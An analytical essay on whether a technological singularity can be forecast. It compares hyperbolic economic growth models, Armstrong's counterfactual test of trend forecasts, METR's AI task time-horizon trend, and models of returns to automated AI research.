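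Roodman objected instead to Garfinkel's definition of the hyperbolic hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy. That definition requires b = 1, but any value above zero eventually produces an infinity. Garfinkel's own regression on population up to 1700 gave a range for b of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range is consistent with exponential growth (b = 0), but also with an exponent nearly as large as Roodman's.

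Roodman is right about the mathematics, but a forecast also needs a date. If the economy is growing at a rate r, it reaches infinity in 1/(b·r) years. At 3 percent a year, that is 33 years if b is 1, 61 years if b is 0.55, as Roodman estimates, and 333 years if b is 0.1. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 therefore allows any date from the early 2090s onwards, or no infinity at all. Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047 because it has the economy growing faster than it actually is. With the same exponent and actual growth of 3 percent, the date moves to the late 2080s.

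Even if past growth came in separate jumps, future growth could still lead to a singularity. If each of Hanson's modes lasts for about nine doublings, a mode that doubles every two weeks would be over in eighteen weeks. If the next were 150 times faster, it would last less than a day, and the whole infinite series would end soon afterwards. But if growth comes in jumps, the forecast depends on whether there will be another one, and two transitions are very little evidence about that.

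### What a real pattern would say about computing

The evidence for some past acceleration is strong even without the ancient data. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says it seems undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution than before. That is a reason to doubt any forecast that treats the growth of the last fifty years as permanent. Christiano concluded that another acceleration may or may not come, and that even this was an important change from assuming the future will resemble the recent past. The history supports roughly that conclusion, but it doesn't support a date. The population curve of 1960 failed, and it was the one pattern precise enough to predict a date in advance.

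Even if the hyperbolic pattern were real, it would describe population and economic output. Neither Kremer's equations nor Roodman's include the price of computation or the number of transistors on a chip. Someone could accept a singularity in world output in 2047 and still expect Moore's Law to end. Someone who rejects that singularity could expect chips to keep improving in an economy that never grows faster than 3 percent.

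Between 1965 and 2015, the number of components on the largest chips doubled about 27 times. Yet population growth began to slow within a few years of Moore's 1965 forecast, and world output has been falling behind Roodman's fitted trend since about the same time. Growth might have slowed even more without computers, but they did not keep the world economy on a hyperbolic path. If chips were the latest stage of a general acceleration, that acceleration should have been easiest to see in those fifty years.

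Hanson's model does allow one fast-growing industry to change the whole economy. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took around a century to double, and the economy later reached a similar pace. Computing could likewise be an early sign of the next growth mode. But Hanson also observes that many processes grow much faster than the economy around them, and that almost all slow down once the economy's size limits them. A steady doubling time is not enough to show that computing is one of the rare exceptions. Someone would also have to explain how cheaper computation could replace the workers, energy and materials that still limit everything else.

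## Is a narrow trend forecast sounder than a law of all history?

Moore, Kurzweil and Hanson each extrapolated a past pattern without fully explaining its causes. Stuart Armstrong found Moore's Law convincing and the other two patterns dubious, but he wanted a better reason than his own impression. A critic can accuse Hanson or Kurzweil of forcing unrelated processes into one model, but either could reply just as easily that the critic is ignoring what the processes have in common. In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012), Armstrong suggested imagining changes to history and checking whether the forecast would still match the outcome.

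### How the test works

Call the past trends T, the model's prediction P and the real outcome O. The model derives P from T alone. Armstrong looks for two kinds of alternative history, both consistent with what we know about how the world works:

1. T changes, and P with it, but O stays the same.
2. O changes, but T and P stay the same.

If either is easy to find, the model probably doesn't work. The trend T is evidence for O only if Pr(O | T) is higher than Pr(O). If O varies as much among histories that share T as among histories in general, the two probabilities are equal, and knowing the trend doesn't help the forecaster.

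Suppose someone claims that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his 95 theses in 1517. An asteroid landing in the English Channel would have prevented that dominance without affecting the theses. If a Luther-like preacher had appeared in 1217, and the Church had burned him or everyone had ignored him, the predicted date would have moved to 1617 but little else would have changed. The starting event (T) and the outcome (O) can therefore each change without the other.

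The claimant would protest that "unless an asteroid hits" was obviously implied, and that Luther mattered only because people could read and had printing presses. Armstrong welcomes this reply because the claimant has now stated assumptions about literacy and printing that others can check. The test has therefore improved the model, even if it hasn't refuted it.

### Hanson, Kurzweil and Moore

Hanson's model uses the growth rate of the economy in each past growth mode and the time between modes. According to Armstrong's summary, it predicts another mode about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution, with an economy that doubles every week or two. Hanson thought this would require workers that people can copy like software, either AIs or emulations of human brains.

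T is easy to change. People could have kept hunting almost indefinitely in a worse climate, and farming could have come much earlier if there had been hundreds of domesticable species instead of 30 to 40. Charles Babbage could have finished his mechanical computers for the British government. O is easy to change too. If people were descended from a hibernating species, their brains might be easy to preserve, slice and copy, and the first emulations might have come in the 1960s. If brains were more delicate, emulation might still be centuries away. The economic record before the 1960s would look the same in both cases.

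These large changes to natural history are a fair test of Hanson's economic model because he claims that the growth rates alone are enough to make predictions. If the date of the first brain emulation also depends on continental drift and the supply of tameable animals, the growth rates are not enough to predict it.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has the same problem. It covers all of evolution, including its disasters, so Armstrong feels free to add hypothetical ones. He can imagine moving an asteroid, or the Toba eruption of about 74,000 years ago killing every human.

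Armstrong found it harder to imagine what would have stopped Moore's Law. He considered what would have happened if silicon had been scarce, Intel had gone bankrupt early, photolithography (printing circuits with light) had never been discovered, or computers had lacked some important use. None of these changes would clearly have stopped the doubling, which had already continued through changes in technology, culture and the purposes of computers. Since he didn't know what caused the trend, he couldn't say what would disrupt it, and he concluded that it was resilient.

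Some of this evidence concerns computing more broadly, not the number of components on a chip. Armstrong used "Moore's law" loosely, to cover processing speed and disk capacity as well. The trend in components per chip cannot have survived the change from vacuum tubes to chips, because it applies only to chips. A more serious problem is that a trend can pass his test because nobody knows enough about its causes to imagine a convincing way it could break.

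More is known now. Bloom and colleagues later estimated that research effort had to rise 6.8 percent a year to keep transistor counts doubling every two years. Suppose effort had stopped rising in 1990. The record up to 1990 is unchanged, so T and P are too. But if each doubling gets harder at the rate they estimated, the yearly growth rate t years later is 0.347/(1 + 0.068t), and total growth over 20 years, in natural logarithms, is

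(0.347/0.068) × ln(1 + 0.068 × 20) = 4.4.

That is 6.3 doublings instead of ten. A less profitable industry would be enough to produce this history, without an asteroid strike. Moore's Law is therefore less resilient than it looked in 2012, although breaking it this way would still take an industry-wide change lasting many years.

### How fair is the test?

One commenter on the essay complained that Armstrong used disasters to argue against Hanson and Kurzweil but was easier on Moore. An asteroid that killed half the world's population in 1985 would certainly have stopped Moore's Law, and so would a worldwide conversion to Amish principles.

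Armstrong replied that a tester may vary any kind of event that occurs in a model's timeline but is not stated to matter. Kurzweil's timeline includes mass extinctions, and Hanson's includes pandemics and times when few humans were left alive. Moore's includes recessions, but they seem to have had no effect on the doubling. Political change might affect it more. Armstrong mentioned some evidence that communist states had no Moore's Law in their own computer industries, so a global communist takeover might force the forecaster to add the condition "in a market economy".

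Under this rule, a law of all history has to hold through every kind of accident that history contains. That seems right, because anyone who proposes such a law claims more than Moore did. It also means that a narrow trend forecast satisfies the rule partly because it covers less.

Another commenter asked how anyone can judge whether an imagined history is plausible. People can imagine things that turn out to be impossible, and if plausibility depends only on the critic's word, the whole argument does too. Armstrong answered that the critic has to give causal reasons for each change. The defender can then attack those reasons, show that the model already excludes the change, or give up the model.

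In the debate about the Industrial Revolution, Armstrong suggested that the ancient Greeks, who had simple steam engines, might have industrialised. Commenters who knew more about engines replied that a useful one needs iron that can hold pressure, parts made precisely enough to fit, and coal cheap enough to compete with animal power. The Greek example probably fails. Even a Greek industrial revolution wouldn't refute Hanson, because the next growth mode might have followed three centuries later in that world too. Armstrong's hypothetical in which brains are easier or harder to copy is a better argument, because it leaves the whole economic record unchanged.

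An unknown common cause could also rule out histories that seem plausible. One commenter said that after a couple of million years of hunting and gathering, people began farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, and thought this too close to be a coincidence. Others suggested the end of the last ice age as the cause, but the first commenter objected that farming began far from the ice. Armstrong accepted that if farming had to begin when it did, for whatever reason, Hanson's model became more likely and his own alternative histories harder to defend. But whatever fixed the date of farming may be unrelated to the growth rate of industry or to brain emulation. Hanson needs one process behind all the transitions, and the seven origins of farming are evidence about only one transition.

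The test may also mostly measure the amount of data. A commenter counted about 25 doublings for Moore's Law and about four growth modes for Hanson. Anything that has repeated 25 times has already been through recessions and changes of technology, so it is bound to seem robust. Armstrong answered that Hanson and Kurzweil include Moore's Law in their data and therefore have at least as many data points. He received the convincing reply that Hanson extrapolates from one growth mode to the next, so his trials are whole modes or the transitions between them, and chip data don't add any.

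Twenty-five is a generous count of independent cases for Moore's Law too, because successive doublings come from many of the same companies and research programmes. Even if they were independent, they would be much stronger evidence for the next doubling than for the next twenty. After 25 doublings, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 96 percent chance of one more, but only a 57 percent chance of twenty more.

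One participant doubted that imagined histories were appropriate at all, but still distinguished Moore from Hanson and Kurzweil. Moore chose a well-defined variable with accurate figures and forecast only ten years ahead. The participant thought Hanson and Kurzweil had fitted a curve to a few ill-defined and dissimilar "revolutions" and extended it into the far future. That is too harsh on Hanson, whose figures for recent centuries are reasonable. But the participant's criteria are useful for comparing forecasts, because anyone can check them without inventing a history.

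### The length of tasks that AI completes

The most discussed trend forecast in AI has much the same form as Moore's. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing.

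METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, and a system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

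The length of a system's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were about five times shorter than 50 percent horizons, which makes k about 0.86. On the same curve, a system succeeds 99 percent of the time only on tasks about 1/200 as long as its 50 percent horizon, or about three and a half minutes for a 12-hour horizon. This figure is only a rough illustration, because METR has not measured 99 percent horizons, which would require many more short tasks.

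According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could complete only tasks that took a programmer about two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, which is 14 doublings in seven years.

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of period matters a lot for a forecast, because going from 12-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, roughly a year of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings.

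| Data behind the rate | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 4.2 years | spring 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 years | autumn 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 years | late 2027 |

The trend looked steadier in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues found that the rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11 percent of the rate for the whole period. Some of the later change comes from the new tasks, because the old set gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. But even the old set showed a clear speedup.

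*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 post, extended both the seven-month and the four-month rates to 2030. The post called this irresponsible, a fair warning, but the faster rate gave a concrete forecast that AI would do month-long software tasks by the end of 2027.

### How good is the measurement?

METR's variable is less well defined than a count of components. Its value depends on which tasks are in the set, and those tasks mostly require programming skills. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours can be a common unit of difficulty for tasks as different as writing software and discovering the laws of electromagnetism. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

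Even among software tasks, the same proportional increase in the time a task takes people does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

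The best systems crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so it may account for some of the apparent speedup since 2024, but it can't account for all of it. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That rise was entirely above 30 minutes and amounts to a doubling about every 113 days, although both horizon estimates have wide margins of error.

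Errors in the human times affect the forecast less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which moves a forecast date by about three and a half months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. However, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time would be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

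The most immediate problem is that METR has too few long tasks to measure the most capable systems reliably. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecast that systems will complete 2,000-hour tasks therefore extends seven doublings beyond the reliable range. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive, because a single 2,000-hour task takes one person a year of full-time work.

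*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. It used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Systems did worse on work that required judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

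*How to game the METR plot* gives a reason the trend might not hold for other work. AI companies train their systems heavily on machine learning and computer security tasks, which make up much of METR's set, so the horizon may grow fastest on those tasks. This could happen even if the companies aren't trying to improve their METR results.

Figures from inside AI companies support this concern about the level of the trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A 12-hour horizon would suggest a much higher success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that horizons at 80 percent success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates that convert a general index of AI ability into METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times longer.

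The evidence about growth is more mixed. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and by October on 35 percent of tasks twice as long. The task length at which they succeed 23 percent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam points out that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Both can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones.

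### Comparing the forecasts

The table compares four forecasts on the points that made Moore's look different. It also gives the number of independent trials for each and whether the predicted event resembles anything in the record.

| | Moore in 1965 | Kurzweil's singularity in 2045 | Hanson's next growth mode | METR's trend, extended to 2,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the variable | Clear: components per chip at the lowest cost per component | Clear for computing per dollar, but the milestones share no single quantity | Clear for world output, but brain size replaces it before humans | Fairly clear, but depends on the choice of tasks |
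| Data quality | Few points, all from real chips | Fair for computers, poor for milestones | Poor before modern times | Fair up to a few hours, unreliable above 16 |
| Independent trials | At most 6 doublings, in one industry | 4 handovers between technologies | 2 transitions, or 3 with animal brains | At most 14 doublings, in one industry |
| Horizon relative to record | 10 years from 6 | 40 years from about 100 | About 100 years from 2 million | 2 to 4 years from 7 |
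| Does the event resemble the record? | Yes, chips with more components | No | Partly, earlier jumps in growth | Yes, longer software tasks |

Years are a poor measure of how far a forecast extends beyond its data when the pace of change differs so much between the two. Moore's forecast was the longest relative to its record, and it still came out well. Kurzweil forecasts 40 years from a century of data, but his curve contains about as many doublings between 2000 and 2045 as in the whole twentieth century. Hanson's forecast covers only a century and draws on two million years of data, but it depends on a third economic transition when the record contains only two.

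A forecast can do well on most of these points and still fail. Von Foerster and colleagues had a clear variable, a long record and a short horizon, but they predicted an infinite population, which was unlike anything in the record. Moore's forecast required only that growth continue at the same rate for another ten years.

METR's trend is closer to Moore's forecast than to the other two, as long as it is used to forecast only software tasks. It also shows little sign of reaching infinity at a finite date. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. Growth has been faster since then, which could be either a continuing acceleration or a single change of rate, as with Kurzweil's chart of computers.

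### From longer tasks to a singularity

Some researchers infer much more from the trend than that AI will complete longer tasks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who says some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Many of the premises behind such forecasts are still disputed.

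There is evidence that the pace of AI progress can change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the speedup to the use of AI in research, while Naam cites two economists who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. If horizons also grow faster, AI will be able to do 2,000-hour tasks sooner. That would still be a forecast about task length, and extending it to superintelligence requires an argument about causes.

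Armstrong's test shows why METR's trend is not enough to predict an intelligence explosion. AI systems could keep improving at tasks that a computer can check while remaining poor at deciding which research is worth doing. METR's record would then be the same, but no intelligence explosion would happen. This scenario isn't far-fetched, because METR's November results already show some of that difference. Systems might acquire better judgement soon, but we can't tell from the record of task lengths whether they will.

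The same applies to chips. Suppose imitating a brain took a million times more computation than Moravec estimated, or nobody had found a good way to train large neural networks. Component counts would still have grown much as they did, at least until the recent demand for AI chips, but a singularity would be much further off. Moore's Law therefore fails Armstrong's test as a forecast of a singularity, although it does fairly well as a forecast of component counts.

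## Can a singularity be predicted without a pattern running through history?

Someone can accept that neither chips nor economic history points to a singularity and still expect one, because they think machines that design better machines would speed up their own improvement. This forecast needs evidence that machines would have that effect, but it doesn't need a pattern in past growth. For example, physicists in 1939 could predict a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had seen one, because they could measure how many neutrons each splitting atom released.

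### Good, Solomonoff and Hutter

I. J. Good's 1965 argument uses no data. It rests on the premise that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted in Walsh, 2016, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*). Even if the first such machine could build better ones, an explosion doesn't follow, because Good did not say how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to design. If every improvement is smaller than the last, machines could go on improving forever without an explosion.

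Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modeled the idea mathematically in 1985. As Kendiukhov (2020) explains in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the model tracks the effective size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people. That size depends on how much money goes into AI and how much computing power a dollar buys, which grows exponentially.

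In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, calls the central idea Solomonoff's law and considers it the most compelling argument for a singularity. He gives it in a form that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Yudkowsky states the computing trend in three ways: computing speed doubles every two years, every two years of work, or every two years of work as the researchers experience it. Human researchers have always thought at about the same speed, so all three fit the past equally well, but they give different forecasts once machines do the research.

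The third version gives the same kind of series as Yudkowsky's Recursive Moore's Law, with two years of work per doubling instead of eighteen months. If machines match human researchers today, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

If the sum is S, halving every term gives the same series without the first 2, so S/2 = S − 2 and S = 4. If the speedup takes effect continuously instead of after each doubling, the total is 2.9 years.

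Hutter remarks that the trend, which he calls Moore's law, then predicts its own breakdown. It breaks by speeding up, not by slowing down as people usually expect. From the same data, a forecaster who extends the line expects computers to be four times as fast after four years, while one who takes the line to measure progress per year of research expects infinite speed by then.

Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent infinite speed, but that present computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching them would still transform the world. He also distinguishes faster thinking from better thinking. If a simulated society and everything in it sped up together, its members would notice no change. Walsh similarly observes that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. But this is a weak objection to Solomonoff's series, which starts with machines that already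 do research as well as people.

A more serious problem is that the series treats the full two years as thinking time. Suppose six months of each doubling go into building factories and making chips, which faster thinking does not shorten. The doublings then take 24 months, 15, 10.5, 8.25 and so on, but never less than six. Computing would eventually improve four times as fast as before, so the old trend would still break, but growth would be exponential again and never reach infinity.

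### The condition for acceleration

Solomonoff's series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. A simple model drops that assumption. Let A be the level of technology and R the research effort, and suppose that

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. It is below 1 if researchers mostly duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they mostly help each other. As before, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

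While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies and universities can hire. If machines do it, better technology means more or faster researchers, and in the simplest case R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doubling times get shorter only if λ is greater than β. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

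With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. The eleventh takes a quarter as long as the first, and the infinite series takes 7.7 times as long as the first. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the eleventh takes four times as long as the first and progress fades. Solomonoff's series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which assumes that ideas never get harder to find. Kremer's population model has a similar loop, with people in place of machines.

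When λ is greater than β, growth is hyperbolic, with an exponent b equal to λ − β. Kendiukhov starts from computing power that doubles every 18 months and calculates that it would become infinite 2.2 years after machines take over the research if b is 1, or 11 years after if b is 0.2. Kendiukhov also shows that b cannot be inferred from the present growth rate, because for any b, some value of the constant k gives the same rate. A longer record of steady doubling by human engineers would not help, but evidence that growth is already speeding up as machines take over part of the work would. This speedup should begin before machines take over all of the work.

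### Hanson and Yudkowsky on past growth

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued in 2008 about whether AI could improve itself very quickly, which they call "foom". Hanson notes that people have always used tools to improve other tools. Sometimes the tools in a group are especially good at improving one another, and they all advance rapidly for a while. These "storms" usually end soon. Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

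Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could become a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart then led a team that built such tools and used them in its own work. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools were years ahead of everyone else's, but they did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson explains that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asks why a small group of AIs should do better.

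Yudkowsky attributes the difference largely to how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's team improved its tools each year, but its members' brains stayed the same. In Yudkowsky's view, past trends came from human researchers working at constant speed, so nobody can extend those trends past the point where researchers speed up.

He is right that Hanson's economic record contains no such case. That makes the record weaker evidence against an explosion, but it isn't evidence for one. Hanson's count of storms is still a good reason not to assume that a feedback loop will be large or lasting just because it exists. Engelbart's experience is relevant to AI companies as long as people do the slowest part of the research. The past also contains information about λ and β, because the number of researchers has grown enormously even though their speed has not.

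### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that research gets harder as it progresses. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond without throwing anything back, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Thorstad argues that machines would have the same trouble because the remaining problems are harder, whoever works on them.

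This is good evidence that β is above zero, but β must be at least as large as λ to rule out an explosion. Thorstad also cites the 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's Law, but this example supports his argument less well. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same 43 years. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, r is 34.7 percent divided by 6.8 percent, or about 5.

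If research effort had grown in proportion to transistor counts, chip progress would therefore have accelerated enormously. It didn't, because more transistors do not automatically mean more chip designers. The figure of 5 is also too high for a workforce of machines using a fixed stock of equipment, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which, as Chan and colleagues point out, includes equipment as well as labour. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, which makes r only about 0.3 if λ is 1. Returns differ so much between fields that neither figure is a reliable guide to AI research.

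Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gives a simple example of how diminishing returns could limit machine intelligence. If the first improvement adds half of a machine's original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, intelligence never more than doubles, even after infinitely many improvements. Solomonoff used the same series to add up waiting times rather than gains in intelligence. Either pattern could describe AI research, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one.

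The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap by claiming that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than an average person, designed a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. At most, it shows that returns were high once. This criticism seems correct, and it applies to any argument based on one impressive jump.

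One of the strongest objections, in Walsh's view, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. In 2016 neural networks were rapidly improving at recognising speech, but people did all the work of improving the algorithms that trained them. That was a fair description of the field then, but it no longer is. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety, and in some situations predicted more accurately which research ideas would succeed. The systems still fail at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. The disagreement is now about how much machines contribute to AI research.

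### Bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad's next objection is that one slow step can delay the whole loop. Faster hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can quickly make all of those thousands of times more efficient. Many defenders therefore restrict the argument to software. Once a company has trained a better AI system, it can use it to develop the next one almost immediately, on the chips it already has.

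Software research has slow steps too. Large training runs can take three months or more, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu work out how much this matters. If researchers can easily replace experiments with more thought, the condition for an explosion is still λ > β. If they can do so only moderately well, λ must first be multiplied by labour's share of the research. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, that share would have to exceed 83 percent. If thought is a poor substitute for experiments, software progress alone causes an explosion only when β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next easier. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers would already have caused one.

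Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. The answer depends partly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible. But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, so experiments may not have to grow as much.

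Tasks that only people can do create a similar limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which research capacity may not grow in proportion to technology, because its growth depends on the slower of two processes, the rise in effective computing power and the automation of tasks that still need people. If a 1 percent improvement in technology adds only 0.8 percent to research capacity, a λ of 1.2 is effectively 0.96. That is less than a β of 1, so progress slows down. In this model, an explosion cannot be sustained if AI systems become much cheaper to run but don't learn to do more of the work.

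Thorstad and Walsh add that physical limits must eventually stop any growth. Chan and colleagues agree that r has to fall below 1 at some point, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. These limits rule out infinite intelligence, which hardly anyone expects, but a large finite improvement could still be enough to cause a rupture in history. Thorstad can fairly reply that defenders must then explain why high returns would last long enough to produce one that large.

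His last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear performance gains in chess, as Felten found, and also in Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. As with chess ratings, whether the gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better system gets done, and that amount is the same however anyone scores the system's intelligence.

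### Estimates of the return to AI research

The available estimates of r for software are a little above 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 1.25, a figure from Ege Erdil and others' 2024 study of fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the same study and concludes that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

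Chan and colleagues report later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes the possibility that progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculated what would happen if machines did all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the last. Doublings now take about four and a half months, so after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. The formula reaches infinity two months later, but Chan and colleagues do not take that literally.

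The table repeats their calculation for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and assuming no bottlenecks.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings (about 500-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 31 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 9 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.1 years |
| 1.4 | 0.76 | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 10 months |

Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 determines whether the formula ever reaches infinity, but it matters much less for the next few years. Even if r is exactly 1, software would become about 500 times as efficient in three and a half years, because it is already improving quickly. At the low end of the widest range, the same improvement would take decades.

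The true value could lie outside these estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly during the period they studied, so some of the progress that looks like better software may have depended on larger machines. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main stage of training, so r could also be higher.

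### How much research do machines do now?

AI companies' published figures on their own use of AI have risen fast. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems' share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

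These figures do not directly measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The amount of code is an even looser measure. All the figures also come from companies that benefit when their products look useful. Still, the figures have clearly risen, and by too much for exaggeration alone to explain.

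Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's contribution is large enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

1. The return to research, meaning the percentage rise in the efficiency of algorithms for each 1 percent rise in research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled every year, which makes the return 1.
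2. The rise in research effort that comes from a more capable AI system.
3. The rise in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms. They put this at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. That is about 4.5 points per doubling.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. The first quantity is 1 and the third is 6.5, so the second has to be above 1/6.5, which means each point on the index has to add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

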